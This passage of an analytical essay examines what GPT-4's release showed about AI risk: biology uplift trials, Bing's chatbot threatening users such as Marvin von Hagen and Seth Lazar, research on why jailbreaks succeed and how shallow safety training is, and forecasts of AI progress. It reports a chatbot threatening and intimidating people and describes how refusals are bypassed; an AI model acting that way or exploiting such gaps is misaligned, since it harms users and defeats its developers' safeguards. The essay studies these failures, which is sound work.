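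GPT-4o had the knowledge. Given a hundred tries at each coding question from OpenAI's job interviews for researchers, it answered 95% of them correctly at least once. But an agent working alone has to get every step of a long task right if it cannot recover from mistakes. Its chance of doing so rises steeply as its accuracy per step improves, just as the chance of a fully correct ten-token answer rises with accuracy per token. At 90% accuracy per step, it would finish a 20-step task about 12% of the time, and at 99%, about 82% of the time.

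By 2026 agents could do far more than GPT-4, which had not got past a login page even with a researcher clicking for it. The popular reading of the TaskRabbit run is still wrong, because researchers wrote the plan attributed to GPT-4. Later progress is not evidence for that reading, since the run would have looked the same if progress had stopped in 2023.

### What the other experts found

OpenAI's other red-teamers mostly looked at misuse, which doesn't require the model to have aims of its own. To test whether GPT-4 could help someone seeking nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons, they put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. OpenAI reported that using GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. The model helped mainly by finding obscure public information and explaining it to people without scientific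 training.

GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, and the longer ones were more likely to contain errors. OpenAI also noted that anyone making such a weapon needs hard-to-get materials and equipment as well as information. The red-teamers tested what GPT-4 could do and did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use it for this purpose.

In a chemistry test, a red-teamer connected GPT-4 to a literature search and other specialised tools and asked it for a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug. GPT-4 found some. OpenAI warned that the same approach could find alternatives to dangerous compounds. This test is better evidence about the future than the TaskRabbit run because the tools ran automatically, although the red-teamer had chosen them and set them up for the purpose.

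The results on computer security were weaker. GPT-4 could explain flaws in a program if the code was short enough, but it was poor at writing software to exploit them, and existing tools were better at finding new flaws. It wrote realistic phishing emails when given background on the target. The red-teamers thought GPT-4 could rival human writers of propaganda in many areas, especially with a human editor. But OpenAI cited earlier research in which political appeals written by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as those written by people. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to do better than GPT-3 at such tasks, partly because of GPT-4's results on related ones.

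OpenAI acknowledged that its red-teamers came mostly from universities and the technology industry in English-speaking Western countries, and that this had probably influenced what they looked for. The red-teamers also chose their own questions. If they tended to choose ones that suited a language model, the hours saved would overstate its usefulness to someone with a whole project to complete. To measure that usefulness, researchers have to randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the results.

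### Two controlled trials in biology

OpenAI carried out such a trial on GPT-4 and published the results in early 2024. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. The experts with access to GPT-4 used a research version that would answer questions the public version was trained to refuse. All the participants answered written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat.

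Graders marked the accuracy of the answers out of 10. With GPT-4, experts averaged 0.88 points higher and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. Each group had about 25 people, and if individual scores typically varied by two points from the average, chance alone would often produce a difference of more than half a point between groups. GPT-4 may have helped experts somewhat or not at all, but the result makes a dramatic improvement unlikely.

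Written answers also don't test the manual skill that much of practical biology depends on. A randomised trial published in February 2026 had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks using either AI models from mid-2025 or the internet alone. On the main measure, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core series, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

If the 153 participants were split as evenly as possible, those percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from nine percentage points worse to six points better, so the trial cannot rule out that AI nearly doubled the success rate. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either.

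The models in this trial were much stronger than the GPT-4 that red-teamers had tested in 2022. If these models gave novices no clear advantage in the laboratory, then the hours of reading that GPT-4 saved were weak evidence in 2023 that it could enable beginners to make biological weapons. Neither trial tested whether AI helps trained scientists with laboratory work, and models released since mid-2025 may help novices more.

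## Jailbreaks and erratic chatbots: evidence that safety training was superficial

People without access to the research version of GPT-4 that OpenAI used in its biology trial had to get around the model's refusals themselves, and they often could. The Bing chatbot had a different problem in February 2023, when it threatened users who had not prompted it to. Some observers concluded that preference training had made chatbots polite but changed little else. They feared that attempts to train values into a more powerful system would be just as superficial.

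### Bing's chatbot in February 2023

Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old German student, got the Bing chatbot to reveal its internal codename, Sydney, and what looked like the rules its developers had given it. He posted a screenshot on Twitter, and five days later he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* quotes the reply, which gave accurate public details about him, called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality" and ended with a smiley face. The chatbot also told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, and then deleted the messages.

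It could be just as stubborn about facts. One user asked for showtimes of *Avatar: The Way of Water*, which had opened in December 2022. According to Fast Company Middle East, the chatbot answered that it was February 2022 and the film was still ten months away, and it would not accept a correction. Fortune (2023) reported that when testers gave it the right year, it told them to change their attitude. The wrong date is easier to explain than the rudeness, because most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021.

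*A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, a New York Times column (Roose, 2023), described the best-known conversation, which lasted two hours. The chatbot wrote that it loved Roose and that his spouse did not. Roose had steered the conversation towards strange subjects, for instance by asking about the chatbot's "shadow self", but he had not asked for a declaration of love.

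Microsoft blamed the chatbot's erratic replies on sessions of 15 or more questions in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing. It wrote that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. This fits the way language models work, because they predict likely text and an argument is most likely to be followed by more arguing. It fits the *Avatar* exchange less well, since that began with a question about cinema times.

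In a follow-up post, also headed *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. By 8 March it had raised the limits to 10 and 120, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023). The limits prevented long conversations but did not change the model.

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Yet Fortune (2023) found that an earlier version of the chatbot had abused a user in India months before, telling the user that nobody would believe a complaint. The problem had already appeared outside the lab, though that version may have run on a different model.

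### What Bing can show about preference training

Bing made threats while running on an early GPT-4, which may have had too little preference training for the threats to show that such training failed on GPT-4. TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down because the model was not adequately trained.

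If the Journal was right, the comparison between chatbots slightly favours preference training. ChatGPT had received more of it than Bing and did not become known for threatening people. Neither did GPT-4 when OpenAI released it under its own name a month later. This evidence is weak, because Bing also had different instructions and could read web pages during a conversation, including articles about itself.

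The episode raises a separate worry about companies. Microsoft apparently released the chatbot despite a warning from the model's developer, while it was competing with Google. Anyone whose catastrophe estimate assumed that developers would always use the best available safety methods had a reason to raise the conditional risk. It is unclear by how much, because a rude chatbot in a limited preview had no means of carrying out its threats, and a company might be more careful with a system that did.

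### How often GPT-4 refused, and how often refusals failed

Users were sharing jailbreaks within days of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. TIME reported that by the following February dozens of researchers had found ways around ChatGPT's safety features, and that one popular method produced violent and sexually explicit text that OpenAI's policies forbade.

OpenAI spent part of the about seven months between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release improving the model's refusals. It reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5 and followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice. On a test of whether a model continues a given text with something toxic, GPT-3.5 did so 6.48% of the time and GPT-4 did so 0.73% of the time.

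Training changed which requests GPT-4 refused, not just how often it refused. An early version gave a general outline when asked how to make a bomb but refused to say where to find cheap cigarettes. The later version refused the bomb request and answered the cigarette one.

OpenAI had made bad behaviour harder to draw out, but it conceded that its models could be "brittle on unsafe inputs" even after RLHF and that GPT-4 could still be jailbroken. It recommended that developers also monitor their products for abuse.

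*Jailbroken*, an academic study published in July 2023, tested jailbreak attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, using harmful requests taken from the developers' own red-teaming. For every request in that set, at least one attack succeeded.

This result is compatible with OpenAI's 82%, because an average over ordinary requests is weak evidence of how a model responds to a persistent attacker. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time, however the user words it. Someone who tries 50 wordings has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one answer, if the attempts are independent. As with Codex's hundred tries, this helps only a user who can recognise a correct answer, and a novice who asks for dangerous chemistry may not be able to.

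### Why refusals fail under attack

In preference training, developers reward a model both for following harmless instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. A user can sometimes word a harmful request so that refusing it would also mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless, and the model may then comply. *Jailbroken* calls this competing objectives.

The other cause it proposes is mismatched generalisation, where a model's abilities extend to situations that its safety training never covered. RLHF uses far less data than pretraining, so a model can understand and answer a request quite unlike any it has learned to refuse.

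*Jailbroken* argues that scale alone will not solve either problem. A bigger model still has to weigh helpfulness against safety, and it learns more from pretraining, so more of its abilities fall outside its safety training unless developers widen that training too. This explanation of why jailbreaks work remains a hypothesis. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent one, but adds that researchers still do not understand well why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

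Later work looked at where in a reply the training takes effect. Because a model writes one token at a time, the chance of a harmful reply can be split into two factors:

P(harmful reply) = P(compliant opening) × P(harmful remainder | compliant opening)

Suppose both factors are 0.9 in a pretrained model, so their product is 0.81. Safety training could lower either factor. If it cuts the first to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, ordinary users will see a harmful reply about once in 1,100 requests. But if an attacker gets the model past the opening, the chance of a harmful reply rises to 0.9.

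*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found evidence of superficial safety training in two openly available models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama-2. The researchers compared the pretrained and safety-trained versions of each model at every position in a reply, and the differences were concentrated in the first few tokens. A model with no safety training would also mostly go on to refuse if the researchers supplied the first words of a refusal. Safety training may therefore have taught the models little more than how to begin a refusal.

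The researchers chose Gemma and Llama-2 because they judged those models' safety training closest to that of the leading commercial systems. It is reasonable to guess that the finding holds for GPT-4, but outsiders could not check because they had no access to its pretrained version. They also note that the depth of safety training may have dimensions other than position in the reply.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through a harmful reply, then examining the model's internal state at that point. The further the reply had gone, the more easily a simple classifier could tell from this state that the content was harmful. The model thus had information about the harm while it was writing, although its output made little use of it. This complicates the idea that safety is purely superficial, but it does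 not show that the model had underlying values against harm, since pretraining alone could teach a model to recognise harmful text.

The shallowness also results partly from how developers train their models. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe replies. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its staged method suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard form of preference training, averaged over three models. Models trained with the staged method also held up better against attacks that bypass the opening of a reply. Even the standard method had some effect that far into a reply, so "a few tokens deep" describes only where most of the effect is.

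### From refusals to values

Connor Leahy, who runs the London AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME within weeks of Bing's launch that reinforcement learning puts a "nice little mask" on a system that remains alien underneath, and that an unexpected prompt is enough to remove the mask. He said Bing was the type of system he expected to become existentially dangerous.

Developers train a model to refuse with the same methods they would use to give it values such as honesty or concern for people. The argument is that if refusal training is superficial and leaves the underlying abilities intact, the values may be equally superficial. A system with superficial values could behave well through years of testing, then act on whatever other motivations it has when it meets a situation its training did not cover. If by then it is more capable than the people overseeing it, they may be unable to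 stop it.

Jailbreaks are better evidence that safety training was superficial than that AI might take over. When someone jailbreaks a chatbot, the harmful aim comes from the user, and the model fails by being too obedient. That matters a good deal for misuse, but a takeover requires a model that pursues an aim nobody gave it, which is nearly the opposite of doing whatever a clever user wants. Bing's threats are closer to what Leahy feared, because no one asked for them. But they came from a model that may have lacked full preference training, and there is no sign that they were part of a plan.

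Mismatched generalisation provides a better link between the two failures because it does not require an attacker. If safety training covers fewer situations than pretraining does, a model working unsupervised on a new kind of problem could accidentally end up in a situation that safety training did not cover. The jailbreaks of 2023 demonstrated that such gaps exist, but not how a model behaves in one when nobody is pushing it towards harm. In that case, GPT-4 usually carried on being a helpful assistant.

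Attackers also search for failures. If a model misbehaves in one situation out of a million, people who look for that situation and share what they learn may find it in an afternoon. In ordinary use, a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about a hundred times a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on the worst thing a single failure can do. For a chatbot in 2023, that was usually an offensive or dangerous paragraph, but it could be far worse for a system that controls its own computers.

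Fragility under attack was also an old problem. Researchers had known since 2013 that changes to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier name the wrong object with high confidence, and a decade of work on defences had not fully solved this. Someone who knew this history should have expected language models to have the same weakness and had little reason to change their estimate when it appeared. Their estimate of the conditional risk might well have been higher already, because ten years without a full solution suggests that the problem is hard.

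The image classifiers also weaken the comparison with a mask. A doctored photograph can fool a classifier that has really learned to recognise ordinary cats. A model's tendency to refuse could likewise be real and still fail under deliberate pressure.

GPT-4's other test results suggest that preference training (RLHF) changed more than the model's refusals and tone, because it also affected accuracy and calibration. TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at these questions before RLHF and much better afterwards, though it had not checked whether the RLHF data contained any of them. The pretrained GPT-4 was also well calibrated, meaning that answers to which it gave a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time, and RLHF made its calibration considerably worse.

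Better everyday behaviour lowers the risk from everyday failures, and some people took it as a sign that values are easy to teach. It is less reassuring about the rare situation in Leahy's argument, which tests on typical requests hardly ever include. OpenAI's 82% and the success of the attacks in *Jailbroken* could both be accurate whether or not the model turns out to be safe.

### What was new in 2023

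OpenAI had not trained the original GPT-3 to refuse requests, so there was nothing to jailbreak. InstructGPT, the preference-trained version that OpenAI described in early 2022, was better at following instructions, and its developers admitted that in most cases it would follow harmful ones too. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, was the first widely used model that regularly refused requests, and so the first that the public could jailbreak.

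GPT-4 added evidence about what a determined safety effort could achieve. OpenAI had a stronger model, advice from its red-teamers and several months to train it further. OpenAI sharply reduced ordinary failures but still could not prevent jailbreaks. After GPT-4's release in March 2023, people could no longer blame ChatGPT's weaknesses on haste.

Microsoft had released an unruly chatbot before. It withdrew Tay in 2016 after less than a day because users had deliberately got it to post racist messages. Bing, by contrast, could turn hostile over a film listing, and it wrote well enough to frighten people. This was new to most people who read about it, but a developer who had worked with pretrained models would have known that they can imitate an angry writer as readily as a polite one.

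### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured how hard jailbreaking has become. It looks for universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across many categories of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that the institute had found one in every system it tested. The report appeared on 18 December 2025 and drew on tests of more than 30 models, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

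Computer Weekly reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. AISI found this improvement only for certain models and categories of request, and the UK government said in its announcement that protection still varied between companies.

Needing several hours of an expert's time to find a jailbreak would deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. Other people would need less time, because they can copy a jailbreak someone else has found until the developer notices. Still, this weakness persisted in every system for three years after ChatGPT, which is a good reason to expect it in the next one, and forecasters who assumed in 2023 that developers would soon fix it were wrong.

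These figures are weaker evidence about a model's trained-in values than the early jailbreaks seemed to be. Several developers now surround their models with separate classifiers that screen requests and replies, so the classifiers may be the reason an attack takes hours instead of minutes. They make misuse harder whatever the model has learned, but they offer much less protection against a model that misbehaves in a way their designers did not think to screen for.

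## Forecasts and trend lines: how surprising GPT-4 was

People can easily misremember what they expected of a new model once they have seen it, so predictions recorded beforehand are more reliable. Some exist from before GPT-4. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast the best scores any AI system would have on four benchmarks by June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

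### The forecasts of 2021

Steinhardt recruited professional forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions, and offered $5,000 in prizes for each question. The forecasters gave probabilities for the whole range of possible scores, so he could check whether they had thought each result plausible.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
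|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying doctored images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results were far in the tail of the forecasters' distributions. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that the forecasters had considered any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. Progress on the doctored images was slower than predicted.

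The MATH result depended heavily on one publication date. Google announced Minerva's score on the very day the forecasts were for. If it had waited another day, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the forecasters had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, so their timing would still have been off by about three years.

The contest's software also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Eli Lifland, a participant, thought that without this limit his MMLU forecast would have had a 40% chance of covering the result, but his MATH forecast would very probably still have missed. Steinhardt had separately paid the group Samotsvety, chosen for its good record, about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. That forecast had no such limit, yet the June 2022 score was already at about its 75th percentile.

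Steinhardt, whose research group had created MATH, did no better than the forecasters. In 2021 he was surprised by how much progress they expected. He believed that most of his colleagues expected even less than he did, and someone had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond models' abilities. None of those colleagues had recorded a forecast, so his account of what they expected is based on conversations.

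### GPT-4 against the forecasts of 2022

Soon after these misses, Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group working out new forecasts for June 2023. He published the forecasts and the reasoning behind them in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022).

For MMLU, the group started with what existing models could already do. Chinchilla held the record at 67.5%, but Minerva was much better at the 19 science and mathematics subjects, with 75.0% compared with Chinchilla's 54.9%. A single model with both strengths would score

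67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

The record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. At three-quarters of that pace, it would rise 10.8 points in a year, to 85%. Adding up the specific improvements the group could think of gave only 79%. Steinhardt allowed for the chance that nobody would publish a better model and settled on a median of 82%.

Accuracy on MATH had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in about 15 months, or 2.9 points a month. Another year at that rate would bring it to 85%, and a year at 60% of that rate would bring it to 71%. Steinhardt's median forecast was 73%, slightly above the slower projection.

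Hypermind's forecasters and the crowd on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from anyone who wants to make them, also answered these questions. The table gives the medians from around the time Steinhardt wrote. The Metaculus figure for MMLU comes from a later comment under *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

| Forecaster | MATH, June 2023 | MMLU, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
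| Metaculus | 74% | 83% |
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

GPT-4 produced both results, although the MATH score came from a version that OpenAI researchers had trained further on mathematics. The MATH result was at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's distribution. The MMLU result was at the 66th, meaning he had given a 34% chance to a higher score. He judged that the Metaculus crowd's forecasts had been slightly better than his.

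Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again, although they had until mid-August 2022 and could have read Steinhardt's reasoning. Their median was lower than the 74.2% he had calculated by combining two existing models. Flan-PaLM passed that score in October 2022, five months before GPT-4's release. Their forecast for MATH was good.

The MATH score understates what GPT-4 could do. The same OpenAI paper reported a score about ten points higher when a second model chose among GPT-4's answers, but Steinhardt excluded it because the training had used data his rules did not allow. Counting it would have moved the result from below his median forecast to above it. He guessed that about 11 points of the improvement over Minerva came from GPT-4 being larger and better trained, and another 8 from training it to write out its solutions in steps.

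On these two benchmarks, the larger surprise came in June 2022, about nine months before GPT-4's public release. Forecasters who adjusted to it were not much surprised by GPT-4's scores. The evidence for this is thin, with only two results and a handful of forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see two independent results both fall in the middle half of their forecast distributions only a quarter of the time, so Steinhardt's success may be partly luck.

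The forecasts also cover only exam questions. Nobody in the contest predicted whether a single model would be useful to both lawyers and programmers, or how well it would combine skills in the way that impressed Bubeck. Someone could have predicted 86% on MMLU and still been astonished after using GPT-4 for an hour.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise, in which 169 people predicted AI progress and threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. Some were experts in those threats, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics.

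The tournament asked about benchmark scores in 2024 and 2030, so it did not test expectations for GPT-4 directly. When the first answers were known, the institute reported the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* It gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
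|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Early in the tournament, shortly before Minerva reached 50.3% on MATH, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a score above 55% by 2024. They later raised their forecasts, and some participants cited the results of Steinhardt's first contest. The experts may have looked better partly because they heard about Minerva in time.

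Both groups also underestimated spending, which matters more for forecasting the arrival of advanced AI than any one benchmark. Planned Obsolescence reports that the groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. In April 2023, Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. GPT-4 finished pretraining in August 2022, so OpenAI had already spent the lower figure before the tournament closed. Anyone who had shared the groups' expectations about spending had good reason to revise them once GPT-4's cost became public.

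The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the questions resolved so far and their estimates of long-term risks. The superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is therefore weak evidence that their low estimates of extinction risk were wrong too. The institute also found that extending past trends beat individual forecasters on average, although many of its questions were about slow-moving quantities, which suit that method.

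### How far arrival dates moved

Steinhardt's benchmarks measure progress up to 2023, but the probability that advanced AI will arrive by a given date depends on later progress. Before GPT-4, several forecasters had recorded when they expected advanced AI, and some had also revised their dates in 2022.

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, revised a forecast she had made in 2020 for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, shared the news on 3 August, more than seven months before GPT-4's release. Along with the ten-year change in her median, she raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. In terms of odds, that is a change by a factor of

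(0.35 / 0.65) / (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

Her most important reason was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough for transformative AI, because the resulting systems could then speed up the rest of science. She had previously assumed that transformative AI would need to do nearly all scientific work. Unexpectedly fast progress on benchmarks came near the end of her list, and she was unsure how much weight to give it. Someone convinced by her argument could therefore have shortened their timeline without seeing any new model.

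Metaculus forecasts moved more abruptly. Its question on "weakly general" AI asks when a single system will pass a set of tests. According to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, these include the mathematics part of the SAT and exploring all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. In April 2022 the crowd's forecast fell from the 2040s to 2033 in about a week, according to the blog New Savanna (2022). Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) linked the drop to the announcements of PaLM, Chinchilla and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2. But its author doubted that these were bigger advances than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and found it odd that they had "used up half our remaining AI timeline".

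Metaculus forecasters may have been correcting an earlier drift toward later dates as much as reacting to news. A commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) noted that the predicted date had moved from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021, and wondered whether people had lost confidence because no GPT-4 had appeared. In the same discussion, Ryan Carey warned that the question's tests were almost solved and that a system could pass them all without being able to automate human work.

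The forecast date for weakly general AI moved earlier again after GPT-4. On 24 March, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) reported that the Metaculus crowd expected it in a little over two years. The Decoder gave the forecast as January 2026, down from October 2042 about a year earlier. If the April 2022 drop started from 2042, it accounts for about nine of those nearly 17 years, so more than half of the change came before GPT-4 was public. ChatGPT may explain part of the rest.

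The Metaculus crowd probably overreacted in 2023, at least by the question's own rules. Its forecast date for weakly general AI, January 2026, passed, and by July 2026 the forecast was August 2028. The forecast on a harder question, about the first general AI system, has changed less. In March 2023 the crowd expected such a system in about ten years, and in July 2026 it expected one in October 2032.

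### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, mid-2022 and late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues at the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at major AI conferences. Unlike the contests, these surveys asked about everyday abilities, so they give some idea of how surprising GPT-4 was outside benchmarks.

Planned Obsolescence uses the 2022 survey to argue that experts were surprised. They expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. Cotra added that many academics had told her privately that GPT-4's programming and reasoning surprised them even after they had used the free version of ChatGPT. This is the best evidence that the benchmark forecasts don't measure surprise in general, though private remarks made afterwards have the same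 weakness as other testimony.

Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* points out, however, that the 352 respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to be writing such history essays by about 2023, which was almost exactly right. GPT-4 was therefore on schedule by the 2016 forecast and early by the one made six years later. The later forecast was worse even though the experts had seen six more years of progress in language models, so its error may reflect how unreliable such guesses are as much as how surprising GPT-4 was.

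The surveys also asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of this was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, up from 738 the year before, and covered more conferences and journals, but the 13-year shift is too large to dismiss easily. The 2023 survey came after the release of both ChatGPT and GPT-4 and cannot separate their effects.

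The exact date is not very reliable. In 2023 the researchers asked other respondents when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the combined answer was 2116, nearly 70 years later than for every task. The two questions ought to have similar answers, but the gap between them is about five times as large as the change in the date for every task since the 2022 survey. The date for every occupation also moved earlier over that period, by 48 years, so the direction of change is better supported than its size.

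Estimates of the risk of catastrophe hardly changed. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of such machines would be extremely bad, such as human extinction. The share who put the chance at 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%.

| Forecast | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's median for transformative AI, 2020 to August 2022 | 2050 | 2040 | 10 years earlier |
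| Metaculus on weakly general AI, April 2022 | 2040s | 2033 | About a decade earlier |
| Metaculus on weakly general AI, over about a year to the forecast The Decoder reported | October 2042 | January 2026 | Nearly 17 years earlier |
| AI Impacts, machines better at every task, 2022 to 2023 | 2060 | 2047 | 13 years earlier |
| AI Impacts, median chance of an extremely bad outcome, 2022 to 2023 | 5% | 5% | None |

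These results conflict less than they seem to. The question about extremely bad outcomes had no date, so expecting advanced AI sooner gave most respondents no direct reason to raise their answers. Many people also answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while some answers change. Still, if GPT-4 had persuaded a large part of the profession that advanced AI was more dangerous than they had thought, the share of respondents giving at least 10% should have risen.

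The tournament's forecasts suggest how much an earlier arrival of AGI could raise estimates of the risk of extinction by a fixed date. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. In a follow-up survey, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered, and from 2% to 6% among the experts.

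Those answers suggest that a superforecaster whom GPT-4 had completely convinced that AGI would arrive by 2070 would have raised their estimate of extinction risk to roughly 1%, and an expert to about 6%. To go higher, they would also have had to raise their estimate of the risk if AGI arrived. However, the participants gave these answers before they had seen GPT-4, and the institute defined extinction less precisely in the follow-up survey than in the tournament.

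### GPT-4 on scales built afterwards

Forecasts measure surprise relative to what people believed, and those beliefs may have been poor. We can also judge how unusual GPT-4 was by scoring it on the same scale as earlier models and checking whether it lies above their trend.

One attempt appears in the comments under *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. It compares the share of MMLU questions that a model gets wrong with its training compute. RoBERTa, a model from 2019, got 72.1% wrong, and GPT-3.5 got 30% wrong with 238 times the compute. If errors follow a power law like the one for loss, the exponent is about −0.16. The commenter guessed that GPT-4 used 55 times as much compute as GPT-3.5, which gives

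30% × 55^(−0.16) ≈ 16%

GPT-4 got 13.6% wrong, which put it nearly on the commenter's line. But the commenter had assigned GPT-3.5 the same training compute as GPT-3, which got 56% wrong. A line drawn from RoBERTa to GPT-3 predicts that GPT-4 would get about 47% wrong, and by that standard it did much better than expected. How surprising GPT-4 was therefore depends on which model the line passes through, since its compute is a guess and there are so few models to compare.

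METR, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), used a scale that doesn't depend on compute. It timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time.

| Model | Date METR used | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
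| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About 5 minutes |

METR's estimate of the time horizon doubled about every 11 months between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Another year at that pace would have brought it to 77 seconds, but GPT-4's horizon was about four times that. On that trend, GPT-4 arrived almost two years early. In January 2026 METR revised its estimate for GPT-4 to 3.5 minutes, which reduces the lead to about 16 months if GPT-3.5's figure stays the same.

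GPT-4 looks ordinary against a longer trend. METR found that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Starting from GPT-2's 2 seconds, that rate gives 4.3 minutes for March 2023, which is between METR's two estimates for GPT-4. It gives 78 seconds for March 2022, twice GPT-3.5's horizon. GPT-4 therefore seemed like a leap partly because GPT-3.5 was below the trend. Nobody could have plotted this trend in 2023, though, because most of the models in it came out later.

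The figures for the early models are also the least certain. METR had to write a separate set of very short tasks to measure those models, because they failed at nearly everything that takes a person more than a minute. GPT-3.5's horizon falls among the short tasks and GPT-4's among the longer ones, so some of the apparent jump could come from a difference in difficulty between the two sets.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-4 scored 125.8 and held the top score for about a year. Epoch estimates that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before, which puts the earlier pace at about 8 points a year. If the best score had been rising steadily at that pace and GPT-4 had only matched the trend, another model should have passed GPT-4 well within a year. GPT-4 may therefore have been up to a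 year ahead of the trend, or OpenAI's competitors may have been slow to train models of the same size. It is hard to tell which, because the index includes few strong models from before GPT-4.

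## How far a foreseeable model should raise an estimate

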